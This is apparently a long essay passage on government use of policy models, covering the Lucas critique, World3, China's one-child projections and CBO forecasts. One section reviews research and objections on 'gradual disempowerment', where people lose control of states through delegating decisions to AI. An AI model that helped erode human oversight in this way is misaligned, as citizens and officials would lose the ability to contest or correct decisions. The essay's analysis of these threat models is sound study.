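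King and Kraemer also argue against giving one model the authority to settle disputes, because any serious model contains its builders' biases and people notice them only by comparing it with another model. Politicians dislike depending on a technique they do not control, since a model that supports their position this year may contradict it next year. If a single modelling group served all sides, one of them would always suspect it.

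This advice is hard to follow when a law depends on a number. Suppose Congress limits the cost of new programmes to $10 billion. A bill's supporters have a model that puts its cost at $8 billion, and its opponents have one that puts it at $12 billion. If each side may use its own figure, the limit will not stop any bill. The sociologist Paul Starr made this point in *The American Prospect* in 1994, after working on President Clinton's health plan. He argued that Congress wanted to restrict its own spending, which works only if there is one authoritative forecast. CBO, which Congress had created as a counterweight to the president's analysts, had become what he called the "official simulator".

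Starr did not like the result. When he criticised an assumption in the model that CBO was likely to use, a colleague told him not to bother. CBO then estimated that the health plan would add $70 billion to the deficit before 2004 and reduce it afterwards. The figure made the front pages, but few people understood that it was so high partly because CBO expected state and local governments to get larger savings. Starr had an obvious interest in the plan, but the complaint has continued. A former congressional aide wrote in *The American Prospect* (2023) that Congress had given its scorekeepers too much power, and that better models would not solve the problem.

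The two positions can be combined. A legislature can give one office final authority over whether a bill breaks a spending rule and still let everyone else run that office's model with different assumptions and publish the results. Starr himself wanted many competing models wherever no rule required a single answer, and all of them to be more open. The office's estimate would still determine whether the bill complied, but members could see before voting how much that estimate depended on a disputed assumption.

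### If every side consults the same language model

Suppose that a ministry, the opposition and a trade union all ask the same commercial language model how a benefit cut would affect employment. The company keeps the model's internal workings secret, and they would not be readable even if it published them. Each side can get an estimate with reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the estimate. There may be no changed parameter for the union to find, because the ministry may have simply reworded its question until it liked the answer. If the company later replaces the model, the union may not be able to reproduce the result.

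The three groups would also lose much of the benefit of counter-modelling. If the language model tends to overlook some effect of benefit cuts, it may do so for all three groups, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Something like this happened in the early 1970s, when the leading commercial economic models failed to predict the jump in energy prices. Kraemer and King found that despite much public criticism, users neither abandoned the models nor made a concerted effort to test each one's accuracy.

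The best reply is that rivals have shared a commercial model before without giving up their arguments. By the time of Kraemer and King's study, every federal body engaged in economic analysis had adopted DRI's model, and accountability modelling depends on such sharing. The rivals needed to be able to change an assumption and see what happened. A language model can help them do that if they use it to write a policy model instead of asking it for the answer. The union could have it draft a small microsimulation of the benefit system, run the program on public survey data and publish the code. The ministry could then object to a particular line of the code. A union or a charity might become able to afford work that once took a specialist firm, which would make King and Kraemer's hope that every side would have models more realistic than it was in 1992.

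This reply is partly convincing, but it depends on how people use the language model. A minister's adviser with an hour to spare can ask for a number much more quickly than they can build and check a model. The union would still need someone who understands the benefit system well enough to notice what the program leaves out, particularly if the ministry's program came from the same language model and leaves out the same thing.

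## The case against planning by model and machine advice

Forrester thought that models would make policy wiser, and King and Kraemer thought that they would at least make political fights better informed. Critics of planning by model doubt both, and they make four arguments. Models fitted under an old policy mislead officials about a new one, because people change their behaviour. Officials may not notice, because precise numbers hide choices that other people would have made differently. Anything that nobody can quantify drops out of the decision. And officials who stop doing the analysis lose the ability to judge it, after which it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the result. These arguments come from different critics, and any of them could be true without the others, but together they describe a government that makes mistakes and cannot find out why.

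### People respond to the policy

The classic argument about changed behaviour comes from the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists call it the Lucas critique. His best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose that in an invented country unemployment is 5% whenever prices rise as fast as people expect, and falls by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds their expectations:

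unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For twenty years inflation has moved up and down around 2%, and people have expected 2%. When inflation was 4%, unemployment was 4%. When prices did not rise at all, unemployment was 6%. An economist who has no data on expectations fits a line to these years:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The line fits the past perfectly, and it implies that the government can keep unemployment at 4% permanently by holding inflation at 4%. When the government tries this, unemployment falls to 4% in the first year, while people still expect 2% inflation. Then they come to expect 4%, and unemployment returns to 5% with inflation twice as high as before. If the government brings inflation back to 2% before expectations adjust, unemployment rises to 6%.

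Lucas explained why surprise inflation might raise output. A seller who sees the price of her goods rise cannot tell at once whether customers want more of them or all prices are rising. She guesses a bit of both and produces more. Once she expects general inflation, she no longer mistakes it for higher demand. The 0.5 in the equation is not fixed either, because sellers in a country with erratic inflation learn to respond less to any rise in price.

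The general argument is that the equations in a macroeconometric model summarise the decisions of people who look ahead. Their best decision depends on the policy they expect, so a change in policy changes the equations. More data from the old policy would not help, since the problem would remain even if economists knew exactly how people behaved under it.

The errors can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy machinery, which on average is available for one year and then unavailable for five. Firms hurry to buy while it lasts. He calculated that introducing the credit increases the stock of machinery firms want by about 4.5 times as much as it would if they thought the credit was permanent. He expected this ratio to be somewhat lower with a more realistic treatment of delays.

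Events seemed to support Lucas. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) quotes the charge by Lucas and Thomas Sargent that Keynesian models of the late 1960s had predicted 4% unemployment alongside 4% inflation. American inflation reached 12% in December 1974, and unemployment reached 9% in 1975. But the economists whom Lucas attacked did not think changed expectations explained the 1970s, and oil prices had also risen steeply. Franco Modigliani, one of them, agreed that a policy can change the structure of the economy but objected to the assumption that everyone understands monetary policy. He thought ordinary people would respond much more to news of a tax cut than to news about money supply growth.

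Defenders of the older models can also reply that most policy changes are small. If the invented government lets inflation reach 2.5% for a year, people have little reason to change their expectations because they have seen such years before. The fitted line then correctly predicts unemployment of 4.75%. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha developed this defence for central banks in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003). Lucas had already rejected as "both false and misleading" the related hope that behaviour changes slowly enough for forecasts to hold for a few quarters. When the government announces that a tax surcharge is temporary, people change their spending habits at once, even if the sum is modest. Even a small measure can therefore make a forecast wrong if it convinces people that the rules have changed.

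Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, and he thought economists could predict the effects of a rule that the government announces and the public understands. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, proposed repairing the existing models along these lines, by letting the expectations in them respond to each policy. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that other economists had shown that the strategy of Lucas and Sargent is open to the Lucas critique too, because people who are good at forecasting policy should also expect the government to change its rules from time to time.

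Forty years later, according to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the French Treasury was using one model that meets Lucas's demands and one that does not. Using both is a sensible response, provided that somebody compares them. The critique also applies much less to some models than to others. A microsimulation of who would pay a new tax on its first day needs only the tax rules and people's present incomes. The critique becomes relevant when analysts use the same model to estimate how many people will work less.

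### Choices inside the numbers

Officials can allow for a model's assumptions only if they know what those assumptions are. Ida Hoos, an American sociologist, argued in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972) that they usually did not. In the 1960s California had paid aerospace companies to study crime, waste, transport and government records with methods from weapons and space projects. Hoos objected that the analysts knew their methods much better than they knew crime or waste, and defined each problem to suit the methods. In her view, their diagrams and figures then made value judgments that nobody had debated look scientific. Quade had wanted to reform systems analysis for civilian use, but Hoos thought the problem was the claim to expertise itself.

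Douglass Lee, a planner, made a more technical case in *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973). He listed seven sins of the big computer models of cities. The models tried to do too much at once, gave results too coarse for planners to use, needed too much data, did not behave as their builders claimed, had too many interacting parts for anyone to follow, suffered from the limits of the computer, and cost too much. The complexity matters most here because, if nobody can trace how a model produced a result, the modellers will adjust the numbers until the output looks reasonable to them, and it will then partly reflect their own opinion. Lee recommended simple, open models that start from a particular policy problem.

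Starr wrote in The American Prospect that by then many urban modellers shared this disappointment, because neither their theories nor their data were good enough for the predictions they had attempted. He also described how easily people accept a model's assumptions. When he complained that SimCity, a computer game in which the player runs a city, penalised mixing homes with shops, his eleven-year-old daughter told him, "It's just the way the game works."

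In *Five Ways to Ensure That Models Serve Society* (2020), a manifesto published in *Nature* early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues turned such complaints into five demands: modellers should test how far their results depend on their assumptions, avoid complexity for its own sake, disclose whose interests and purposes shaped the model, consider what harm their numbers could do, and admit what they do not know. For the invented district, the first demand would mean running the population model with every plausible level of migration and showing the council the whole range of results. The manifesto criticises modellers' habits but still supports the responsible use of models.

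Forrester would answer these critics that the assumptions behind a mayor's hunch are even harder to see than those in a model. The history of weather forecasting partly supports him. Edwards (2000), in *The World in a Machine*, describes how meteorologists had always cleaned their data, throwing out readings that looked wrong and filling gaps between weather stations, partly by personal judgment. To automate this work from the 1950s onwards, they had to write explicit rules for what counts as an error and how to fill a gap. Anyone could then dispute these rules, which had not been possible with a forecaster's instinct.

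But Edwards adds that automation also hid the cleaning. Standard weather data now combine observations with the output of a forecasting model, and other researchers feed these data into further models. A scientist who downloads them may never look at the rules. So a written assumption is easier to challenge than a hunch only if someone has the access, time and motive to read it, and an official with a one-page summary has none of these. King and Kraemer relied on political opponents to have the motive.

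### What has no number

Will Wright, who designed SimCity, told Starr that the hardest problem was deciding what to leave out. Modellers in government have the same problem, and critics suspect that they leave out whatever they cannot measure. Suppose the council in the invented district compares two sites for its new school. The model adds up land prices, building costs and travel time, and a meadow by the river comes out €300,000 cheaper than the other site. The town has held its summer fair on the meadow for a century. A councillor who mentions the fair will have to say what it is worth, and if she has no figure, the fair counts for nothing in the comparison. She can still vote against building there, but she will have to explain to taxpayers why she gave up €300,000. Colleagues who vote for the meadow will have no such figure to justify, even though the town loses its fair.

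Analysts can avoid this by giving the fair its own row in a scorecard like the one RAND used for the Dutch estuary. They can also ask residents what they would pay to keep it, although many people find the question absurd, which makes the answers unreliable. Numbers sometimes draw attention to people whom a decision would otherwise overlook, as the tables of gainers and losers did during food stamp reform.

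These replies are good as long as somebody weighs the rows against each other, but they are much weaker when a rule makes one number decisive. Starr warned in The American Prospect that legislators who put government on "automatic pilot" by tying policy to projected figures hand power to the people who define the models. If a rule bars any bill that increases the deficit, a benefit that doesn't affect the deficit cannot count in a bill's favor, however much legislators value it. A better model of the deficit would not change this, because the legislature excluded the benefit when it chose the rule.

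### Losing the skill and losing track of who decided

A department can correct a bad model if it still employs people who understand the subject, but critics fear that using models gradually removes those people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026), a theoretical paper about government around 2049, describes this as a loop. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and inefficient, so they delegate more of it to AI. People then get less practice and become worse at judging decisions, which makes further delegation look even more reasonable, until nobody can contest the system's decisions. The paper only describes what would follow if officials lost their skills in this way, and experiments would be needed to find out whether they do.

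One objection to this case is that ministers have always deferred to experts. Few of them could check an actuary's pension forecast, and learning how would waste their time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, likewise holds that deference is not harmful in itself, but becomes harmful when, for example, it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not really their own.

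This is right about deference by individuals, but the critics are mainly concerned about dependence. A minister who defers to an actuary can ask a second actuary, and the profession trains new ones. If departments and their contractors all stop training people because the software is cheaper, there will be no one left to ask, even though no single official will have made a mistake by deferring.

Relying on models can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Saltelli and colleagues insist that politicians must not shift their accountability onto models of their choosing. Governments can blur responsibility without AI, but after the probation reform MPs could question the officials in charge, and one admitted a mistake. If a commercial language model had produced the forecast and an official had approved it in an afternoon, she could truthfully say that it had looked reasonable and that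 she had no way to check it, and the company could truthfully say that the decision was hers.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern from one department to the whole state. It argues that people could lose control of their governments through a long series of reasonable-looking decisions to let AI do work that people used to do. This could happen without the sudden takeover by a power-seeking system that many writers on the dangers of AI imagine.

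They start by asking why governments serve their citizens at all, however imperfectly. They credit elections in part, but think the main reason is that a state, even a dictatorship, cannot function without people. It needs taxes, so it has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. It needs soldiers and police, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. It also needs officials and judges, who can use their discretion when a rule would have a cruel result.

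AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems do most of the work, the state can fund itself by taxing the companies that run them. Automated surveillance and weapons would need fewer people to operate them, leaving fewer who might disobey. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which might become too complicated for citizens to understand without an AI of their own. Governments would have strong reasons to accept each change, since it would help them keep up with rival states, save money, and rely less on officials who might build a power base or challenge their superiors.

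Politicians would still formally decide, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards would need more AI to review these systems. In the milder version of this future, services are efficient and crime is low, but votes and protests have little effect. In the worse version, the state treats its citizens as an inconvenience. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy and in culture to speed up this shift, for instance because companies that profit from replacing workers will use their wealth to influence policy. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

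The paper offers a mechanism and some historical parallels, but no measurements. Its best parallel is the "rentier state", which is funded by revenue such as oil and can listen less to people whose taxes it does not need. This parallel makes the argument about taxation fairly plausible, but it also shows how little of the paper's argument rests on advice. A ministry that asks a language model about every bill, but is funded by income tax and employs human police officers and judges, still depends on its citizens for money and staff. Evidence that officials defer to software would therefore support one step of the argument and leave the larger ones untested.

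### Objections to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, questions who would lose power. It accepts that states might neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, but argues that this would concentrate power in presidents, company heads and owners of capital rather than take it from everyone. If their AI systems did what they wanted, these few people could ask whether they were about to lose control and agree on how to prevent it. Its guess is that all humans losing power, even though AI follows its users' intentions, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

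One answer to this objection is that formal authority can become empty, as it did for British monarchs, whose ministers now govern in their name. But the monarchs lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which nobody could overlook. The objection is persuasive about a small elite, though it should not reassure anyone else, since citizens whose votes no longer matter have lost their influence whether a president or a machine has gained it.

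*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also disputes that handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a well-designed adviser might serve their interests better than they do. This may be true, but somebody has to establish that the adviser is that good, and critics fear that officials will no longer be able to. The notes are more optimistic because the process would be slow, so people could study the problems as they appeared and respond with better tools than they have today. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's ability to respond to weaken at the same time, as those who gain from AI acquire more influence over law and public opinion. The two sides disagree about which will happen faster, and neither has data on it.

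The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI in their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's stronger protection of workers, for example, might soften the shock of job losses. Kulveit and colleagues considered revolt but thought that a state with advanced AI could predict and prevent it. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. His argument makes a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness much less believable, but the open conflict he considers more likely is also worrying.

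### Where the three views disagree about facts

Advocates of simulation, people who see models as political tools, and critics of both models and machine advice disagree partly because they value different things. They also make different predictions, at least four of which researchers can test.

- How accurate are the forecasts? Advocates need models to do better than informed guesses, at least about the direction of change. Critics expect large errors when a policy is new or the period is long, as with the population projections that helped to justify China's one-child policy. On the political view, a model can survive a poor record for years if it is useful in disputes.
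- Do simulated people respond as real people do? Advocates hope to try out a policy on a simulated public before a real one. Lucas's argument suggests that the answers will be least reliable for unfamiliar policies, because language models learn from what people wrote under earlier ones. Someone who sees models as political tools would also ask whether a ministry can reword its questions until the simulated public agrees with it.
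- Do officials defer to automated advice? Critics predict automation bias, and a loss of skill over time. The political view predicts selective adherence, with officials accepting the advice that suits them. Advocates expect officials to weigh the advice against whatever else they know.
- Does human oversight work? Advocates count on a responsible official to catch serious errors, and King and Kraemer count on political opponents to do it. Critics think that reviewers will lack the time, the knowledge or the authority. Researchers can test this by planting errors in the advice, counting how many the reviewers find, and seeing whether anything changes when they object.

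## How well long-range models have guided policy

A model that runs to 2100 can influence policy for decades before anyone learns whether it was right. World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), is one of the few long-range models old enough to compare with fifty years of data. It also impressed Song Jian, a Chinese engineer whose population projections helped justify the one-child policy.

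### How World3 works

In 1970 Jay Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a loose group looking for new approaches to social and environmental problems. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home. His former student Dennis Meadows then assembled a team to build a larger version for the Club. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes, 2012) describes the larger model's five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution. The simulation runs from 1900 to 2100.

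World3 is a system dynamics model, so its main parts are stocks and flows. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the number of factories. A flow adds to a stock or takes from it over time. At every step the computer updates each stock with the same rule:

new stock = old stock + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

Feedback arises when a stock affects its own flows, as when factories make the machines for more factories. Effects can also be delayed. A baby boom raises births again only when the babies have grown up. Delays are dangerous in a growing system because growth can continue for years after the conditions that supported it have ended.

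In an invented country, all factories depend on one mine. The country starts with 100 factories and 1,000 units of ore, and each factory uses one unit per decade. While more than half the ore remains, investment adds 50% to the number of factories each decade and wear removes 20%. Once less than half remains, the miners have to dig deeper, so investment adds only 10%. After the first decade there are 100 + (50 − 20) = 130 factories and 900 units of ore.

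| Decade | Factories | Ore left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 130 | 900 |
| 2 | 169 | 770 |
| 3 | 220 | 601 |
| 4 | 286 | 381 |
| 5 | 257 | 96 |

The mine runs out during the next decade. If the country had started with twice as much ore, 2,000 units, the number of factories would have peaked in decade 6 instead of decade 4. The delay is only twenty years because the number of factories using the ore keeps growing.

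World3 has about 150 equations, but only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. Hayes, who translated the whole program line by line, found most of the complexity in the rest, which describe how one part of the world influences another. These equations depend on more than 400 constants and table entries that the modellers had to take from data or guess. Life expectancy, for example, depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. The modellers multiplied these four influences and then limited the result to between 20 and 80 years. They could have added the influences instead, with very different results.

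### What the runs showed, and what critics made of them

In the standard run, population and industry grow throughout the twentieth century, then collapse before the middle of the twenty-first as resources run short. With twice the resources, industry grows further and pollution causes an even harsher collapse. In another run, Meadows's team holds population constant from 1975, but industry keeps growing, uses up the resources and collapses as well. The team avoids a collapse only by stabilising population and industry together, for example with two children per family and just enough investment to replace worn-out capital.

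The team insisted that these runs were scenarios, meant to show how such a system tends to behave. Many readers, including some who liked the standard run, still took it as a forecast.

Critics objected that World3 treats coal, iron and diamonds as a single resource, and that it uses world averages, which cannot show famine in one country and plenty in another. Economists complained that it neglects prices, which rise when a metal becomes scarce and give people a reason to find a substitute. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), written at RAND, concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the case for their model.

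Other critics tested how much the model's results depended on its constants. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, recount that in 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh averted the model's population collapse by changing three constants by 10% each from 1975 onwards. They worked with constants that nobody in 1975 knew to within 10%, including the amount of capital that industry needs for a given output and how long that capital lasts.

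Heath and colleagues then ran the model a million times, drawing the constants at random from plausible ranges. In a sample of 100 runs, some populations peaked above ten billion, about three billion higher than in the standard run. But most runs rose and fell in much the same way, and population grew slowly to the end in only two runs. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Vermeulen and de Jongh chose changes that reinforced each other, while random changes often cancel out. It also supports the model less than it seems to, because Heath and colleagues varied the constants but kept the equations, in which the stock of resources can never rise. If the critics are right about prices and substitutes, that mistake is in all million runs.

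### Fifty years of data

In 2008 and again in 2012, Graham Turner compared World3 with the historical record and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found two other runs closer to the data. Growth stops within about a decade in both, but only one shows a collapse. Herrington adds that the runs rarely differed much in fit. The main weakness of all such comparisons is that the runs mostly show growth up to about 2020, so data from those years can hardly distinguish a run that ends in collapse from one that doesn't.

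*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted 35 of the model's constants by computer to fit eight data series as closely as possible, most of them covering fifty years. The overall error was 18% smaller than in the standard run. In the new run, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

Nebel and colleagues used the same data to set the constants and to measure the fit, so the model was calibrated but not validated. Some of the constants are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The fit to the data on food, resources and human welfare worsened. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak.

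The newest recalibration is a guest blog post that was not peer reviewed. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, reproduced the 2023 run and noticed that it showed a slump in industrial output by 2025 that had not happened. He blamed data distorted by the pandemic, then raised the initial stock of resources by about a fifth so that the model's industrial output followed world motor vehicle production. In his version, industry is at its peak now and population starts to fall around 2030. He admits that it is not yet possible to tell from vehicle production which of three resource figures is right.

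Warm was right to check the earlier date, but predicting a later collapse after the first fails to happen does not make the new date more reliable. World3 still supports the more modest lesson that if growth depends on a finite stock and people respond late, finding more of the stock may delay a shortage by less than they expect. A government could use that lesson to ask how quickly it would notice a shortage, but not to decide when to start rationing.

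### How a population projection works

Chinese leaders acted on a simpler kind of model. To project a national population, demographers divide it by age and sex. For each year, they subtract the expected deaths in every group and move the survivors up by a year. They then multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate for that age, and add the resulting babies as the youngest group. They may also add migrants. They usually summarize the birth rates as the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current rates.

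Differences in fertility compound because daughters become mothers. Imagine 100 million women, and suppose that half of all babies are girls and that every girl survives to have children. If each woman has three children, there will be 150 million daughters, 225 million granddaughters and 338 million great-granddaughters. If each has two, every generation will have 100 million women, and if each has one, there will be 12.5 million great-granddaughters.

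Much smaller differences in fertility also add up over generations. At 2.1 children per woman there are 116 million great-granddaughters, and at 2.3 there are 152 million, or 31% more.

A population can keep growing after fertility falls to two children per woman, because the large generations of girls already born have yet to grow up and have children. In China, the number of women in their twenties doubled between 1970 and 1990, according to *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017).

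### Three billion people, or 700 million

Goodkind reports that Song and a colleague, Li, projected in 1980 that China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050 if women kept having three children each. China then had about a billion. The arithmetic was sound, but fertility had fallen from almost six children per woman in 1970 to less than three by the end of the decade, so expecting it to stay at three meant assuming that the fall would suddenly stop.

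Song also worked backwards from a target. According to Whyte (2015), in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, Song put China's best population for 2080 at under 700 million and calculated that families would have to have close to one child each to reach it. This calculation is reliable, since any competent demographer using the same method would get a similar answer. But the target, which Whyte calls "bizarre", rested on ideas about how many people China could support a century later, and nobody could know what its farms and factories would be like by then.

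A projection of this kind also takes fertility as an input. It can show what would happen if couples had one child, but not whether a law would make them do so or what coercion the state would have to use.

### How Song persuaded China's leaders

Song was a leading missile scientist with an engineering doctorate from Moscow. Susan Greenhalgh, an American anthropologist, argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that this background mattered as much as his equations. Between 1978 and 1980, he used the resources of defence science and the confidence of an elite scientist to rework the Club of Rome's ideas, boldly and arbitrarily in her view, into a mathematics of China's population. With it he redefined the problem and convinced the leaders that limiting nearly everyone to one child was the only solution. Greenhalgh grants that the appeal to science broke a political deadlock over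 population policy, but she thinks it was dangerous to let a defence engineer design a social policy.

Whyte agrees that *The Limits to Growth* strongly influenced Song, but gives Song's projections a smaller role in the one-child policy. Mandatory birth limits began in 1970, and the leaders who followed Mao began to consider a one-child limit in 1978, a year before Song started his projections. They wanted economic growth to raise income per person quickly rather than go into feeding more people. In Whyte's account, Song supplied a scientific justification for a campaign they were already planning.

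The link to the Club of Rome is also easy to overstate because multiplying the number of women by birth rates does not require World3, and World3 gave little support to Song's remedy. When Meadows's team stopped population growth in the model but let industry expand, the industrial system still collapsed. Song seems to have taken from the Club a fear of limits and an enthusiasm for this kind of modelling, but left out the result that population control alone would not be enough.

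Greenhalgh and Whyte may both be largely right. The leaders' economic aims explain why they wanted a stricter limit, and Song's authority helps explain why they chose such an extreme one. If so, the case supports two of the three views of policy models, because the leaders used a model to support what they already wanted, and its scientific prestige then made it harder to argue for a milder policy.

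### What the policy added

Liang Zhongtang, an early critic of the one-child limit, proposed a milder limit of two children per couple, with late marriage and long gaps between births. In 1985 John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that this would keep China below the official target of 1.2 billion people in 2000. Whyte concludes that there was no compelling reason for the one-child limit. Bongaarts and Greenhalgh's calculation was also only a projection, and China passed 1.2 billion in about 1995 under the harsher rules, so Liang's plan might also have missed the target. But missing it by some tens of millions would have done far less harm than the coercion did.

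Whyte estimates that about 70% of the fall in Chinese fertility between 1970 and 2015 took place before the one-child policy. The campaign of the 1970s, which was already highly coercive, achieved this through later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. The state used much more force after 1980. In 1983 doctors performed 53 million abortions, sterilisations and insertions of contraceptive devices, more than twice as many as in 1979, and many of the women had not freely agreed. Yet fertility was higher in 1990 than in 1980. One reason was a new marriage law that unintentionally made it easier to marry in one's early twenties, so more couples had children.

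China now has an ageing population, a shortage of workers and millions of men who cannot find wives. Officials could have foreseen the ageing in 1980, because a population projection by age group shows the number of old people. The shortage of women was harder to predict from such a projection, because it resulted from how parents who wanted a son responded to the one-child limit.

### The quarrel over births averted

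Chinese officials have long claimed that birth planning averted 400 million births. Hvistendahl (2017), in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, traces the figure to a 1990s study by the agency that ran the policy. The study projected the slow decline in the birth rate from 1950 to 1970 forward to 1998, which gave 28.4 births per 1,000 people, and compared this with the actual rate of 15.6. Three demographers, Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang, objected that in 16 countries that had started from similar rates in 1970, birth rates had fallen faster than the study projected, to an average of about 22 by 1998. They did not calculate how many births this implied.

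Goodkind caused an uproar when he projected China's population from 1970 as if its fertility had followed that of other countries, then subtracted the actual population. By 2015 the difference was 360 million people if China had followed Vietnam, 520 million if it had followed the 16 countries his opponents had chosen, and 940 million if it had followed India. Small differences in fertility compound over time. The Vietnam and 16-country projections were 52 million people apart in 1990 and 158 million apart in 2015, although their fertility in those years differed by only about 0.2 children per woman.

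These estimates cover the whole period since 1970. Goodkind attributed 400 million of the 520 million to the one-child era alone. Wang and Cai replied that this relied on a "secret ingredient", the assumption that fertility would have jumped suddenly in 1980 without the policy. Goodkind told Hvistendahl that he had assumed a rise from 2.8 to 4.0 children per woman, because the state had lowered the marriage age and couples were making up for births they had postponed. His critics calculated that his estimate required a rise to 4.6, and pointed out that American fertility rose by less than 0.5 at the start of the baby boom. Wang called the paper "morally irresponsible", and he and Cai asked the journal to withdraw it or release the reviewers' comments.

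Goodkind's best evidence is that China was still poor when its fertility fell to 1.5 births per woman. Its income per person was $2,880, less than a third of Thailand's when Thailand reached the same fertility level. This makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to economic growth, as Whyte comes close to doing for the years after 1980. But Greenhalgh told Hvistendahl that nobody can statistically separate the policy's effect from that of the social changes around it, and no later census can show what would have happened without the policy. It is plausible that the policy has reduced China's population by hundreds of millions since 1970, but the claim that most of this reduction came from the one-child limit depends too much on the assumed jump in fertility.

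### A budget projection with a score

Long-range budget projections are easier to judge because they can eventually be checked against actual results, and the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes reviews of its own errors. In January 2001, it projected federal surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011, but the government ran deficits totalling $6.1 trillion.

| Fiscal year | Years ahead | Projected in January 2001 | Actual | Gap |
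|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1 | $313 billion surplus | $158 billion deficit | $471 billion |
| 2006 | 5 | $505 billion surplus | $248 billion deficit | $753 billion |
| 2011 | 10 | $889 billion surplus | $1,300 billion deficit | $2,189 billion |

This is a harsh example, since the decade included two recessions and a financial crisis. Most of the total gap came from new laws, including large tax cuts and spending on two wars. Since a baseline assumes unchanged law, that part was not CBO's mistake, but anyone who planned to spend the surplus was still wrong. CBO's reviews of other years also find that its errors tend to grow the further ahead it projects, though usually by less than in this case. CBO also makes thirty-year projections, but most of those periods won't end for years.

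The projected surplus helped make the case for a tax cut that then made the projection wrong. In January 2001 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank, told senators that the government might soon pay off its debt and start buying private assets, and that he preferred a tax cut to that. Congress passed one within months.

But a year later CBO had corrected its projected surplus for the same ten years down to $1.6 trillion. Congress could have changed course then, and its failure to do so is hard to blame on the model.

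### Scenarios that claim no accuracy

Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, has taken another approach to AI by setting out five scenarios. Officials are meant to test policies against all five. The office describes the scenarios as "a structured way of exploring plausible AI futures" (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

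Suppose a department wants to sign a ten-year contract for software that processes benefit claims. If AI improves slowly, the department may pay for features that never work. If AI improves very fast, the software may be obsolete in two years. If one company comes to dominate the market, the price may triple once the department has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. The department can see from these invented futures that it should ask for the right to leave early.

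A scenario exercise is easy to defend because it has no forecast error to measure, but this also makes it hard to improve. A forecaster who is repeatedly wrong can be embarrassed into changing her methods, while someone who writes five scenarios can usually point to one that came close. Auditors could still check whether the scenarios led any department to change a plan, and whether events soon diverged from all five. They should also look for officials who quietly treat one scenario as the expected future, as many readers of *The Limits to Growth* did with its standard run.

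### Which long-range uses the record supports

How far ahead a projection is useful depends on its subject. Almost everyone who will be 65 in 2046 is already 45, so a pensions ministry can estimate their number from death rates and migration, which usually change slowly, and can reasonably commit money now. The children who will start school in 2046 have not been born, and planning their classrooms requires a guess about the choices of people who may still be at school themselves. For those classrooms, a ministry would do better to buy land that it could sell again if the guess is wrong.

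How often a government reconsiders its policy also matters. CBO replaces its baseline at least once a year. China kept one-child restrictions until 2015, although fertility had been below replacement level since the early 1990s and the assumption behind the 3 billion projection had long been false. Long-range models are most defensible where officials can reverse the policy and must review the numbers on a fixed date. A single projection decades ahead was never good enough evidence for a policy that forced women to end pregnancies, because no later correction could undo what the state had done to them.

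## What models can say about jobs

Governments seldom find out whether a model correctly predicted a policy's effect on employment, even though these predictions usually cover only a few years. Nobody can count the jobs that would have existed without the policy, or the births China would have had without its birth limits.

For taxes and benefits, analysts mostly use microsimulation, which models individual households instead of national totals. The National Research Council's *Microsimulation Models* (1991), part of a review of American agencies' models, traces the idea to the economist Guy Orcutt. In the 1950s, he wanted something more realistic than the models of the whole economy he had worked on.

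### From a survey to a budget figure

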